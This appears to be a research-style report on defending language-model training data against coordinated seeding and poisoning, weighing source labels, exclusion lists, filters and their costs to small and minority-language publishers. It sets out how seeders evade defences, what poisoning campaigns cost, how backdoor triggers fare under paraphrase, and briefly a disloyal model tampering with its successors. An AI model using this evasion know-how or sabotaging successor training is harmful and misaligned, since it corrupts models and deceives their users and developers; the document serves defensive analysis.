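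The best available estimate of what a developer would lose by removing user-written text comes from retrieval. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026) blocked sites where users write the content, which supplied about 17% of an AI research tool's sources. The average quality score of the tool's reports fell only from 4.30 to 4.26, although the scoring was not very sensitive to source type. A training corpus might lose more, because users' posts are the main text on forums and question-and-answer sites. A developer should exempt those sites from comment stripping and judge them in other ways.

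### Source labels

Models normally train on text with no record of where it came from. *The SMeL Test* (2025), a benchmark of how well models judge sources, points out that a model must then distinguish sources mainly by style, which a seeder can imitate. Metadata conditioning restores the missing information by putting a label in front of each document.

*Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (Gao, Wettig and colleagues, 2025) describes a version called MeCo. For the first 90% of training, each document begins with its host's address, such as en.wikipedia.org. The model can use the address to predict the text that follows but doesn't learn to predict the address. The last 10% of training omits the addresses so that the model also works without them. A model with 1.6 billion parameters trained this way on 160 billion tokens matched the average score of an ordinary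 model trained on 240 billion.

The addresses also affected the finished model's answers. The model got 60.9% of common-sense questions right when the prompt began with the address of a trivia site, and 53.6% when it began with the address of 4chan, a message board known for offensive posts. After testing meaningless codes in place of addresses, Gao and colleagues concluded that labels work mainly by grouping documents from the same source.

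Other experiments suggest that a model can learn which labels to rely on. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) gave famous people invented aliases. They put one random tag on statements about the aliases that agreed with the rest of the training text, and another on statements that contradicted it. When later trained on new statements, the model absorbed more from those with the reliable tag.

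The effect was small, and in one test the model learned even more from text with a tag it had never seen before. If web addresses work the same way, a seeder could escape a bad record by registering a new domain. The team also warns that models could learn widespread falsehoods more readily if they seem consistent with other text. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) raises a similar concern. Marking useful documents with a special token reduced the harm from mixing in seven times as much junk, but the useful documents were the ones whose facts appeared many times, which is also true of a seeding network's claims.

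Slocum and colleagues provide evidence against relying on labels. They rewrote their false documents to cite well-known institutions, invented ones or none, and the changes made no difference to what the model accepted. Disclaimers that the documents were false helped only with the most absurd claims. However, their model had not trained with source labels, so it had less opportunity to learn which sources to discount.

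Nobody appears to have tested source labels against deliberate seeding. Users don't put a web address in front of their questions, and a model might repeat a claim it learned under Pravda's address even when the question doesn't include that address. MeCo omits the labels in the last 10% of training, when text can be unusually influential, so a developer who uses it should keep suspect sources out of that stage.

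*Beyond URLs* (2025) found that only detailed labels speed up training, so a simple "low trust" label may achieve little. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) used artificial languages to show that labels can make a model worse at working out the context of a short prompt. On real news text, *MAPLE* (2026) found a modest but consistent benefit from keeping source information.

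Labels may also help a developer trace a false answer to its source. *DebugLM* (2026) trained a model to name the dataset behind each answer, and the model was right about 96% of the time. But it only had to distinguish five datasets, and a separate small classifier did slightly better.

### Exclusion lists

An exclusion list removes every page from the sites on it. On 12 October 2026, GDI published a proposal to exclude sites attributed to hostile states from chatbots' searches, using a "dynamic" list that its maintainers would keep updating. In GDI's own test, the list removed the sites from the search results but did not clearly change the chatbots' answers.

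A list may work better on a training corpus, because the developer can apply it to old pages with hindsight. The best time to apply it is just before training, so that the list includes the latest discoveries.

Blocking all of news-pravda.com covers any subdomain the operator adds later, but a newly registered domain escapes until somebody reports it. A developer could hold back any new site that shares an advertising account or unusual page code with a blocked one. This would catch careless operators, and a person could release the innocent sites.

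Even an accurate list is useless if nobody applies it. The Insider's *ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok bypass EU restrictions on Russian state propaganda* (2026) describes a Reporters Without Borders investigation that found most chatbots still gave users access to content from sanctioned Russian state media, more than four years after the EU blocked RT and Sputnik.

A wrong entry on a shared list can remove an innocent site from many developers' corpora at once. Maintainers should publish the evidence for each entry and the dates it covers, so that developers don't discard an earlier owner's honest work because of what a buyer did later.

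### Rewriting text with a model

Rewriting web pages with a model offers little protection against false claims. When Graf and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini paraphrase pages in the style of Wikipedia, about two thirds of the planted brand claims survived, and about half of those kept their question-and-answer format.

Rewriting was much better at removing backdoors. When the team planted harmful answers together with a trigger phrase, 70% of the answers survived rewriting, but only 6.7% of the triggers did. A paraphrase is supposed to preserve meaning, so it keeps false claims but drops odd strings.

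Rewriting suspect text can make propaganda harder to find, because it replaces awkward translation with neutral prose and removes wording that the copies shared. A developer should therefore look for networks and duplicates before rewriting anything, and keep the original text.

Different instructions might help. *Data Darwinism Part II* (2026) includes a prompt for cleaning medical text that tells the model to delete unsupported claims or hedge them with phrases such as "has been reported". Using this approach on the whole web would also weaken or delete many true statements, since most people don't cite a source for everything they write. It could also miss a false claim with a false citation. For example, the model might leave the Zelenskyy story unchanged because the story named a Belgian radio station.

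### Filtering with a model trained on seeded text

Rewriting, stance detection and many quality checks use language models, which may have been trained on text from the same campaign. A model that has learned a false claim is less likely to flag it, so the claim can pass into the next corpus and the next model.

Young's *If It's Nice, Do It Twice* proposes filtering a corpus with a model trained on it, training a new model on what remains, and repeating. If each round removes a fraction p of the remaining harmful text, the share left after n rounds is (1 − p)^n. With p = 0.8, three rounds leave 0.8% of the harmful text.

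The proposal's weak point against seeded text is its assumption that p stays constant. If the models accept 10% of the seeded text as true, that 10% survives every round, and about 10.7% of the seeded text remains after three rounds. The process eventually produces a corpus whose own model would accept everything in it, but a corpus full of one campaign's claims could also meet that test. Young acknowledges that the result is only self-consistent and that the models' judgement may drift. No experiments support the proposal.

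Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* describes a more extreme version, in which a secretly disloyal model does most of a company's AI research and tampers with the development of its successors. Ordinary seeding requires only a filter that shares the campaign's errors, even unintentionally.

A developer could filter with an older model, trained before the campaign grew, but its training data would not cover recent events. Asking questions that depend less on what the model learned in training, such as whether twenty articles cite the same source, is safer. Code is even easier to check, because a developer can run it. Zhang and colleagues found that 93.6% of Poison Fountain's code passed a public pipeline, although 66.5% of the samples contained errors. With any filter, people should check some of the text it keeps as well as the text it rejects.

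### Well-meant seeding

Aaron Silverbook's plan is a good test of whether motive should matter. In *Flood the internet with stories about AI being nice*, he guessed that models train on about a billion words of fiction about AI, and that the AI misbehaves in 70% of it. He estimated that doubling the friendly share would cost about $7,000, and received a grant towards it. His progress report, *Silicon Morality Plays*, describes the first result: 5,000 AI-generated novels that retell existing plots, including *Huckleberry Finn*, with a helpful AI companion. He released them as a single download for people to experiment with, so developers can choose whether to use them, a choice they would lose if the novels were scattered across hundreds of websites.

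One position is that the developer should judge a seeding campaign only by whether it is coordinated. The developer then doesn't have to decide which causes are good, and can treat a government, a company and a charity alike. Developers also have a commercial interest in text that makes AI look friendly, so an exemption for hopeful stories would be hard to defend when other groups asked for one. Good intentions also don't guarantee good results. *Mess AI* proposes corrupting training data to prevent superintelligence, even though it says this would lower the chances of ever building an aligned AI, meaning one that reliably does what people want.

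The other position is that developers should judge suspect text by its content, because coordination does no harm in itself. A health agency that publishes the same vaccine advice on forty sites is coordinating, and a dangerous lie can come from one person with one website. Fiction about a kind robot also doesn't mislead anyone about real events, such as a war. There is some evidence that such fiction could do good. The model that Tice and colleagues trained on stories of well-behaved AI made far fewer bad choices. Developers also judge content already, whenever they use a quality classifier.

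But judging text by its content could go badly wrong when the text is about AI. A developer who removed every frightening account of AI would also remove safety research and honest criticism of the developer's own products, and users may need to ask about both.

The two positions are easier to reconcile if developers cap how much of any coordinated campaign gets in, then use content to decide whether to remove the rest. Hopeful novels spread over disguised sites would face the same cap as any other campaign, while dangerous medical lies would be removed entirely. The health agency's advice could stay, since a model learns nearly as much from one copy as from forty. A developer who wants more hopeful stories can write them or take them from an open collection, then test their effect. Tice and colleagues' result supports doing that, because they chose the stories and controlled the amount,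 but it gives no reason to exempt stories that strangers have planted across the web.

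## Who loses when small and new websites are downweighted

Capping a correctly identified campaign does little harm to honest publishers. Downweighting sites because they are new or have few links harms them more, because honest sites with these traits far outnumber seeding sites. The harm is also uneven. Links, age, hosting and prose style partly reflect a publisher's money, audience and language, so different signals downweight the same kinds of publisher.

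### Honest sites that look suspicious

| Publisher | What counts against it | Why an honest site has this trait |
|---|---|---|
| Local newspapers | Few links, and text that also appears elsewhere | Outsiders rarely link to news about one town, and much of the other news comes from an agency or a parent company |
| Personal sites | Few links and informal prose | The writer has no editor and no publicity |
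| Minority-language publishers | Few links, and prose unlike a quality classifier's examples | Few other sites in the language exist to link to them |
| New outlets | A young domain | Every outlet starts with one |
| Specialists | Few links, and pages full of technical terms, lists or tables | They have few readers, and ordinary prose doesn't suit the material |
| Publishers in poorer countries | Cheap shared hosting, and English that differs from British or American usage | They have small budgets and write in their own variety of English |

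Penalties on small and new websites can compound. Suppose a developer keeps half the pages from sites with few links, a fifth of the pages from sites under a year old and half the pages from sites on cheap shared hosting, and multiplies the three weights. The developer then keeps one page in 20 (0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5) from a new Welsh news site with all three traits, even though the site may have all three only because it is new.

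Where a website is hosted is a particularly poor guide to whether it is honest. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) reports that 51.3% of a sample of 175,000 pages from C4 were hosted in the United States. India had 3.4% as many pages as the United States, Pakistan 0.06% and Nigeria 0.03%, although each has tens of millions of English speakers. C4 probably does contain little text from those countries, but many publishers also rent servers abroad. A developer looking for coordinated networks could therefore wrongly group a Nigerian newspaper with the other customers of a cheap foreign host.

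### Audits of existing filters

Researchers have audited filters that judge a page's wording, but apparently not weights based on links, age or hosting. The audits are still relevant because any losses from these weights would add to those from the existing filters.

The oldest figures are for C4, a dataset built from an April 2019 web crawl. C4's developers discarded every page that contained a word from a list of offensive terms. Dodge and colleagues estimated that this removed 42% of documents in African American English and 32% in English associated with Hispanic Americans, compared with 6.2% in English associated with white Americans. Only 31% of the discarded documents they sampled were in clusters of largely sexual content. Other clusters concerned science, medicine, law or politics.

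Newer filters mostly have the same bias. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) ran 16 automated filters on equal numbers of web documents in African American English and in the English associated with white Americans. Thirteen were more likely to remove the African American English documents. The dialect made up about 0.03% of documents in FineWeb but 0.0009% in FineWeb-Edu. These shares are rough, because the team identified the dialect with a classifier trained on tweets, as Dodge's team had done. Native speakers who checked C4 texts that the classifier had labelled African American English found features of the dialect in fewer than half.

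*Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), a review, reports that quality filters trained on Wikipedia and similar text also favour writing from wealthy, educated and urban areas. The evidence is a 2022 test of the filter used for GPT-3 on articles from American high-school newspapers. The filter's scores didn't track factual accuracy, so this bias didn't help keep out falsehoods.

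*AboutMe* covers a much wider range of publishers, drawing on 10.3 million websites that have an English page describing their owner. The research team took one other page from each site and applied ten filters. A set of rules on length, repetition and symbols removed 25.9% of pages by individuals and 28.3% of those by organisations, and nearly all the filters removed a smaller share of individuals' pages even when the topic was the same. One language filter was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page from eastern Asia as one from northern Europe. Some pages had a translation beside the English, and language filters misclassified some product and place names as another language.

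The team found no significant relationship between filter scores and a country's gross domestic product. This is compatible with the newspaper result, which compared richer and poorer areas within one country. The comparison between countries covered only English-language sites, and people who own such sites in poor countries may be unusually well educated or well funded.

Personal sites do fairly well when a filter scores their text, but this may not hold once a developer adds reputation weights, because the sites would probably score poorly on links.

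Filters can also remove text about a group, whoever wrote it. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) examined 72,659 sentences from Common Crawl that at least one of four filters had flagged. C4's word list accounted for 76.8% of the flagged sentences that mentioned transgender people and 48.5% of those that mentioned cisgender people. The figures were 61.4% for women and 47.3% for men. The sample left out sentences that passed every filter, so these percentages don't measure how often the list flags sentences about each group.

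Two students reviewed 500 of the team's sentences and would have kept 88.5% of those the filters flagged. The share may be lower for filters in general, because the team chose many sentences on which the automated systems disagreed.

### Strengthening state media

Favouring established hosts can strengthen state media, which are usually old and well linked. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) searched FineWeb and FineWeb2 for two kinds of state media: outlets whose content a government controls, such as RT, and editorially independent public broadcasters, such as the BBC. Their dataset, WorldStateMedia, contains 118 million articles. Government-controlled outlets supplied 39% of the state-media pages in English crawls in 2013 and 93% in 2025.

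Most of the rise in controlled outlets' share of pages happened in two jumps. In 2016 the number of pages from controlled outlets more than doubled, while the number from independent ones held steady. From late 2024 the number from independent outlets fell several-fold, probably because their publishers blocked crawlers. The team applied each outlet's 2025 label to every year, and those labels count Voice of America and its sister stations as controlled. With labels from 2022, the share still rises from 33% to 82%, so the trend doesn't depend on using the 2025 labels.

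The effect on a whole English corpus is small, because state media of both kinds supplied only 0.19% of pages in 2025. They supply far more of the text in some smaller languages.

| Language | Pages from state media | Controlled outlets' share of those | Controlled outlets' share of all pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uyghur | 17.8% | 58.5% | 10.4% |
| Belarusian | 7.8% | 59.9% | 4.7% |
| Norwegian Nynorsk | 7.7% | 0% | 0% |
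| Serbian (Latin script) | 7.0% | 95.5% | 6.7% |
| Hausa | 7.0% | 2.7% | 0.2% |
| Khmer | 6.8% | 85.1% | 5.8% |

Giving established hosts extra weight would therefore help an independent broadcaster in Nynorsk, but in Khmer it would mostly help controlled outlets. The 10.4% figure for Uyghur is harder to interpret because the 2025 labels also count Radio Free Asia, an American-funded station that has published in Uyghur, as controlled. The figure may therefore include both Chinese state media and some of their critics.

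Li and colleagues also tested what happens when one state's outlets dominate a model's sources, though in retrieval rather than training. They asked four models which country each of 251 disputed territories belongs to, in the languages of the countries that claim it. A model's answers varied more between languages when it received articles only from the state whose language the question was in than when it received articles from every claimant. Mixing the claimants' media made the answers more consistent but not more accurate, judged against Wikipedia, so a variety of state outlets is a poor substitute for independent sources.

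### What a small language loses

Suppose 30% of a language's text comes from hosts under a year old and a developer weights those hosts at 0.2. The language loses 24% of its text (0.30 × 0.8). The developer can restore the total by sampling the remaining text about 1.3 times as often, but this doesn't bring back anything that only the new sites covered. In the table, state media supply 17.8% of the text, the same share as in Uyghur, and all their hosts are more than a year old.

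| Source | Pages before | Pages after weighting | Share of the remaining text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosts under a year old | 30 | 6 | 7.9% |
| State media | 17.8 | 17.8 | 23.4% |
| Other established hosts | 52.2 | 52.2 | 68.7% |

State media's share grows by almost a third, even though they have published nothing more. In a language where new hosts supply only 5% of the text, the same weight would remove 4% of the text. A uniform rule therefore does the most damage in languages where new hosts supply more of the text.

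The loss may still be worth accepting if much of the new text is seeded. If a third of it is, weighting new sites at 0.2 removes 8 seeded pages and 16 honest ones out of every 100 pages in the language, and the seeded share falls from 10% to 2.6%. But if the developer can identify the seeding network, applying that weight only to the network removes the same 8 seeded pages and no honest ones. Penalizing all new sites makes sense only when the developer has good reason to suspect seeding and can't identify the network.

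### Does a training weight cost a site anything?

A developer might reply that downweighting a site in training data, unlike lowering its search ranking, doesn't reduce its traffic. Publishers complained to the European Commission about Google's penalties because a lower ranking threatened their income, but a blog keeps its readers when a developer leaves it out of a corpus. Some publishers, including the independent broadcasters that blocked crawlers, prefer to be left out.

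That answers the objection on behalf of site owners, at least for now, but most of the harm falls on the model's users. In Badoni and colleagues' tests, text from the least central hosts helped models with science and factual knowledge. Users who ask about poorly covered places probably lose more. *Building High-Quality Datasets for Portuguese LLMs* (2025) describes one benchmark on which models made far more errors about the economies of poorer countries, and another on which they recalled events in the United States much better than events in France or Brazil. It attributes these gaps to limited training data and cites an audit in which South American sources made up less than 0.2% of the average dataset.

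Sites and institutions may also lose visitors as people ask chatbots questions they used to type into a search engine. *Where Should I Study?* (2025) tested which universities three small open models recommend. Llama 3.1 8B, which had the widest range, named universities in 48% of the world's countries, and Gemma in 17.4%. A university that chatbots never mention could lose applicants without learning why. These gaps exist even without a defence against seeding, and nobody has measured how much reputation weights would widen them.

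Since site owners can't see training weights, a developer also can't treat the absence of complaints as evidence that the weights are accurate.

### Reducing the errors

One remedy is to set a separate threshold for each language. *propella-1* (2026) compares six European languages in FineWeb2, which applies one pipeline to all of them, and finds large differences in the quality, type and commercial slant of the text. A single cutoff could therefore be too strict for one language and too lenient for another. Removing the lowest-scoring fifth of every language would still produce unequal error rates, because one language may contain a great deal of seeded text and another almost none. It would be fairer to set each language's cutoff so that it removes the same small share, perhaps 2%, of sites that people have checked and found honest.

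Separate thresholds don't necessarily require a separate classifier for each language. *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) used an adapted English classifier to choose training text in other languages. On two tests for regional or cultural bias, the resulting models did about as well as models trained on text chosen by a natively multilingual method. But both methods kept only the top 10% of documents, so the comparison can't show what local knowledge both discarded.

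A developer can also reserve a quota for new hosts. In the worked example, requiring them to supply at least 15% of the language's text would raise their weight from 0.2 to about 0.41 and reduce the language's loss of text from 24% to 18%. The developer would need to limit how much each operator can contribute, or one prolific network could fill the quota. Ostendorff suggests that crawlers similarly reserve part of their budget for exploring more widely while their operators monitor coverage by language and type of content, but he has not tested this.

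Ostendorff's data also suggest that developers could add text from small publishers. He estimates that 62% of the good pages Common Crawl missed in one crawl were on about 370,000 lightly crawled hosts with high quality scores, which made up only 6.5% of all hosts. Sites ending in .uk accounted for 23% of the missing pages, and the sources included regional news publishers. Crawling these hosts more deeply would add more local reporting without relaxing any defence. Developers would still have to license text from publishers that block crawlers.

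Appeals could correct some individual mistakes. Dodge and colleagues recommend giving the public a place to report problems with a corpus. A developer could extend this to reputation weights by letting owners look up their site and ask for a review. A local newspaper could offer its company registration and examples of original reporting. Seeders would appeal too, so reviewers would have to verify the evidence. The process would favour owners who know about AI training and have time to complain, and it would not help an archived site whose owner has died.

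Auditing errors by group can find mistakes that nobody reports. The developer collects honest sites of each kind, such as local newspapers, personal sites and publishers in each language, runs them through the whole pipeline, and compares how much text from each kind remains. Testing one filter at a time would miss how penalties compound. Stranisci and colleagues recommend publishing how often each filter flags text about different groups, and those rates should cover all the text, including what passed every filter.

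The samples also have to be fairly large. If a pipeline wrongly removes 20 of 200 honest Khmer sites, the true error rate could plausibly be from 7% to 15%, so the difference from an 8% rate for English sites might be chance. The smallest languages may not have 200 honest sites to sample. In those languages, a developer could pay speakers to review every host and would not need a reputation score.

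## How seeders adapt and what it costs each side

Most defences also remove some text from honest publishers, so a developer needs to know how much each one costs a seeder. A filter that a seeder can get around for a few dollars doesn't justify losing much honest text.

### A simple cost model

Suppose each attempt to place a document costs c and succeeds with probability p. To get n documents into a corpus, a seeder needs n/p attempts on average, at a cost of

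C = c × n/p

Graf and colleagues estimate the number of attempts a seeder needs as n/p, where n is the number of documents required and p is the probability that a comment is included. With p at 0.13% and n at 250, which was enough for Souly and colleagues' backdoor, the result is about 192,000 attempts. Graf and colleagues don't give a price per attempt. At an assumed one cent each, the campaign would cost about $1,900, and a filter that cut p tenfold would raise this to $19,000.

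Planting a false claim may take more documents than planting a backdoor. The larger numbers in this table are Slocum and colleagues' range for false claims, although pretraining could require far more or far fewer.

| Documents needed | Cost at p = 0.13% | Cost at p = 0.013% |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | $1,900 | $19,000 |
| 2,000 | $15,000 | $154,000 |
| 10,000 | $77,000 | $769,000 |

These totals assume that the seeder pays a cent for every crawled page they try, including the majority that have no comment section. If the seeder skips those pages, each comment has about a 4% chance of surviving into the training data, so 250 documents take only 6,300 comments and cost $63. If moderators delete nine in ten comments before the crawler arrives, the cost rises to $630. The dollar figures are therefore not very informative on their own. The relative increase in cost is more reliable, because a filter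 that cuts the survival rate tenfold makes any of these campaigns ten times as expensive.

A cost of $19,000 would probably deter a hobbyist or a small shop that wants chatbots to recommend it. A large company could treat it as advertising, and for a government it would be negligible. In September 2025 Clock Tower X, a firm led by Donald Trump's former campaign manager Brad Parscale, registered a contract to work for Israel until the end of that year. Sludge's *Israel's New U.S. Influence Campaigns Target TikTok, Churches, and ChatGPT* (2025) values the contract at $6 million, while Drop Site puts it at $46.5 million. The work included websites meant to influence chatbots' answers, as Parscale confirmed in the Washington Examiner's *Israel funds front websites*. $19,000 is 0.3% of the smaller figure. According to OC Media, Russia reportedly planned to spend about $165 million on influence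 abroad, with a focus on Armenia, though that covers far more than websites.

Parscale's sites are easy to remove because each has a statement at the bottom that Clock Tower X distributes the material on behalf of the State of Israel. A developer can search for that statement, as long as the search runs before text extraction discards the footer.

### Volunteers

Volunteers work for free, so making seeding more laborious deters them only if they lose interest. A Reddit group devoted to poisoning AI gained 46,000 followers between January and August 2026, according to AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026). Coordinated posts claimed that Trump had died of rabies after the vice president bit him, and DuckDuckGo's AI search summary temporarily repeated that he was dead. Reddit told AdNews that it had taken no action against the group because the posts were clearly satire.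 The incident shows that volunteers can quickly influence a search summary, but it is little evidence that they can influence a trained model, because training data would also include years of reporting on a living president, not just a joke from one week in June.

Volunteers appear to have had little effect on training so far. Zhang and colleagues checked eight public addresses where volunteers served poisoned or meaningless text. Five contributed none of it to Common Crawl in the first half of 2026, in some cases because they blocked AI crawlers or loaded the text by script. The archive stored 14 documents from Poison Fountain and 495 from Nepenthes, a well-known tarpit. The count for Poison Fountain may be too low, because other websites can relay its text under their own addresses and the text changes with every request.

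The team also checked whether Nepenthes pages reached a finished corpus. Common Crawl archived 36 of them in two 2025 crawls, and FineWeb's text from those crawls contained one. That is about 3%, the same rate as in the team's reconstruction of FineWeb's pipeline, which is some evidence that such simulations give realistic values of p.

Volunteers have to recruit and share instructions in public, which gives developers a way to find them. Zhang and colleagues recommend using these disclosures to identify sources, because this works even when the seeded text looks normal.

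### How seeders respond to each defence

| Defence | Likely adaptation | Cost to the seeder | New trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reputation scores | Old domains and links from established sites | About $180 for an average bought link | A site that changes subject, or old articles that gain a link |
| Network detection | Separate hosting, accounts and designs | Mostly labour | Sites with no visible connection that keep publishing the same stories |
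| Duplicate removal | Paraphrase | About a cent per article | Many versions of one claim |
| Source scores | Text on other people's sites | From almost nothing for a comment to $461 for an average paid article | Text that doesn't fit its host |

**Reputation.** An ordinary new domain costs roughly $10 a year, and a lapsed one can cost as little. Zhang and colleagues cite a calculation by Carlini's team that about $60 worth of expired domains would have been enough to poison 0.01% of either of two large image datasets. A domain with a good reputation probably costs more, and when it lapses and changes hands, its archived history has a gap followed by pages on a different subject.

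Seeders can buy links at published prices. BuzzStream's *The Cost of Link Insertions, Based on ~420k Sites* (2026) found that 62,916 sites offered to add a link to an existing article, for $179 on average. A better reputation adds surprisingly little to the price. In BuzzStream's *Link Building Pricing and Costs* (2026), the average rises from $113 on the sites with the weakest links to $461 on those with the strongest, though only 120 sites are in that top group. One link from a very central host can give a site most of that host's harmonic centrality, so a few hundred dollars might defeat a score based on that measure. But an article that suddenly gains a link after years without changes is a sign of a sale, and a developer can find such articles by comparing crawls.

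Earned links, like those that Pravda gets from writers who trust its articles, are harder to detect because they are genuine.

To evade network detection, a seeder can give each site its own server, accounts and design. These cost little per site, but the seeder loses much of the saving from running a hundred sites with one program.

Splitting a campaign works especially well against a defender who checks the data in separate parts. Pathak and Sharma (2026), in *Coverage Is Not Containment*, tested a detector that looks for bursts of similar documents arriving in a searchable database. When the database was divided into parts and each part received at most one planted document, the detector detected no burst. A developer who searches for duplicates separately within each of 32 parts of a corpus, as Olmo 3's did, can similarly miss duplicates that fall in different parts.

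**Duplicate removal.** Silverbook budgeted $7,000 for at least 300 million words of hopeful AI fiction, or at most $23 per million words. At that rate, a 500-word paraphrase meant to avoid duplicate removal would cost about a cent. A human writer costs far more, which is probably part of why paid articles are so much more expensive than paid links.

Machine-written text can leave a statistical trace, but seeders can reduce it by changing how they generate the text. Lu and Zhang measured perplexity, which is how hard a text is for a language model to predict. Their fabricated news articles had a median perplexity of 2.9, compared with 8.9 for real news, and a filter that discarded 5% of real articles caught every fabricated one. After they changed one generation setting, the filter caught only 31%, and the articles that got through were still effective. Seeders can't remove the repeated claim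 without abandoning the campaign, so it is a more durable trace.

**Source scores.** A seeder who can't build a trusted site can pay to publish on one. BuzzStream's *The Cost of Guest Posts, Based on 500k Sites* (2026) gives an average price of $461 for an article on someone else's site and $7,209 for the best sites. At the average price, 250 articles would cost about $115,000 even if filters removed none of them, so posting comments looks much more attractive.

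Sites that sell sponsored articles have to advertise, so a developer could compile a list of them, much as BuzzStream did. BuzzStream rates 96.2% of these sites as low quality, and 39.6% get no visitors from search engines, so downweighting their sponsored articles might lose little good text. However, the ratings are meant for marketers, and a struggling local newspaper may also sell the occasional article. To find seeded comments, the developer can look for ones unrelated to the article, although ordinary readers also go off topic.

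### When the seeder owns the sites

The first formula works less well for a network like Pravda, because its operator controls the pages. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, FineWeb's pipeline kept 8.7% of a raw Common Crawl sample that was 28.1% English, so it kept about 31% of the English pages. At that rate, if the crawler collects every page, a site owner needs about 800 pages, which cost $8, to get 250 into the corpus. A tenfold cut in p raises the cost to $81.

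The main expense is setting up the sites, and replacing them if defenders identify the network. If F is the cost of setting up a network and q is the chance that defenders identify it before training, the seeder needs 1/(1 − q) networks on average. The expected cost is

C = (F + c × n/p) / (1 − q)

If a network has 88 sites, as Pravda did in CheckFirst's latest count, and buys one of the strongest links for each, F is about $41,000, including the cost of the domains.

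| Chance that defenders identify the network in time | Seeder's expected cost |
|---|---|
| 0% | $41,000 |
| 50% | $83,000 |
| 90% | $415,000 |

Cutting p tenfold adds $73 to the cost of one such network, but raising the chance of identification from 50% to 90% adds more than $300,000. The prices are illustrative, and the formula assumes that a seeder has to start again from nothing. But the difference is so large that a developer facing networks should probably spend more on finding operators than on scoring pages.

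The plan for a German imitation encyclopedia in the leaked Russian papers shows how editing speed limits a real operation. The operators planned to edit 100 articles a month, which would cover only 0.6% of the encyclopedia's 200,000 pages in a year. The Khodorkovsky blog's *Projects 2026*, a translation of the plan, gives the same monthly target for the Armenian version, which had more than 50,000 pages. The plan includes no budget.

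Copying pages is evidently much easier than editing them. Almost all the German pages would be ordinary encyclopedia text that makes the site look genuine, so the n in the cost model is closer to 1,200 a year than to 200,000. If FineWeb's rate for English pages applied, about 370 of a year's edited articles would survive, but they would cover many different subjects. The limit of 100 edited articles a month may not last, because language models could do the editing for very little money.

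### When planted text is the majority

Some defences compare sources and follow the majority. Like Lu and Zhang's median forecasts, they fail once fabricated text outnumbers the rest.

Nobody has established whether a trained model also tends to accept whatever most of its sources say. If it does, the n in the cost model depends on how much honest text there is. For an event with 3,000 honest articles, a seeder would need to get more than 3,000 documents past the filters. For a subject nobody else has covered, one might be enough. Counting operators instead of documents makes a majority more expensive, because the seeder has to set up many networks that appear unrelated.

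Stricter filters can help a seeder. One of Lu and Zhang's systems kept up to ten articles per question, and another kept only the five most relevant. On average, 4.1 of the ten were fabricated, compared with 3.7 of the five, because the fabricated articles were written to fit the question and scored higher for relevance than real news. A quality classifier could have the same effect on a training corpus if seeders write in the style it scores highly.

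Published tests often miss this kind of adaptation. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (Kumar and Sahaym, 2026) reviewed 21 evaluations of defences against poisoned search results. At least eight used planted text that contained the user's question word for word, which makes the text easy to recognise. When Kumar and Sahaym deleted the question from one standard set of planted passages, a published filter missed 76% of them, up from 19%. Twelve of the evaluations gave no false-positive rate for the setting the defence would use in practice. An attacker who knew how Kumar and Sahaym's own detector worked got 97.7% of planted documents past it.

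### A mathematical limit on filters

Pathak and Sharma argue that filters that inspect new documents on arrival, however well designed, can't protect a database that a chatbot searches for answers. In their attack, ten documents that each look harmless fill all ten search results for one question. In a full test, the chatbot repeated the planted claim for 88% of the questions they attacked, compared with none before the attack.

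Their theorem applies to any filter that sees only the embeddings of the documents arriving together and a fixed set of reference questions. It states that

recall − false-positive rate ≤ TV

Total variation distance (TV) measures how much groups of planted documents differ statistically from groups of innocent ones. It is 0 if the two kinds of group are identical and 1 if they never overlap. With a TV of 0.05, a filter that wrongly flags 1% of innocent groups can catch at most 6% of attacks. A filter has to treat groups that look the same in the same way, so the share of attacks it catches can exceed the share of innocent groups it flags by at most the TV, which here is 5 percentage points.

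The theorem doesn't show that TV is small in practice, and the evidence for that is mixed. The best classifier that Pathak and Sharma could train caught 4.2% of attacks and flagged 3.8% of innocent uploads, which is barely better than chance. But the researchers had constructed those innocent uploads by placing groups of real documents in the same region of the embedding space as the attacks. When they left innocent documents in their natural positions, the classifier separated them from the attacks perfectly, even when the documents were on obscure subjects. The study doesn't establish how often real uploads fall where the attacks do, and it doesn't rule out a better classifier.

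The inequality holds for any test on any kind of evidence, so it also applies to training data. But TV may not be close to zero there, because a developer can also examine hosts, links, crawl dates and registration records, and extra evidence can raise TV but never lower it. Pathak and Sharma explicitly exclude filters that use provenance from their result.

A detector built for search checks whether recently added documents answer many users' questions or only one. It caught every attack with a false-positive rate of 1%, although its designers expect attackers to respond by waiting or by generating searches of their own. Developers can't use this method to select training text, because nobody has asked the future model any questions yet. They could use visitor numbers instead, since Drop Site reports that most of Parscale's sites get only a few hundred visitors a month, but many honest personal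 sites get no more.

The limit therefore matters most for a seeder who writes ordinary prose on other people's sites about a subject with little coverage. The additional evidence about the host then concerns an innocent person, not the seeder.

### The developer's costs

The computing costs below assume $2 per GPU-hour, as before, and the review cost assumes $30 an hour.

| Expense | Approximate cost |
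|---|---|
| Training a 1.3-billion-parameter model to test a filter | $600 |
| Reviewing the 20,465 flagged hosts in the earlier example | $150,000 |
| Embedding and clustering 15 trillion tokens, with a fixed number of clusters | $340,000 |
| Retraining a 70-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens | $9 million |

The first figure assumes eight GPUs per node and comes from Graf and colleagues, whose largest model took about nine hours on four nodes. The last figure scales that run up in proportion to parameters and tokens, and excludes staff, failed runs and later training. Searching the whole corpus for repeated narratives would therefore cost about 4% as much as retraining the model once. That search would cover every campaign in the corpus, whereas each seeder has to pay for its own campaign.

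Checks vary widely in how much processing time they need. Pathak and Sharma's search for bursts of similar documents added about 10% to the time needed to store each one. In Kumar and Sahaym's tests, a method that looks for contradictions between documents took more than seven seconds per question on a desktop processor and rejected 42% of harmless documents.

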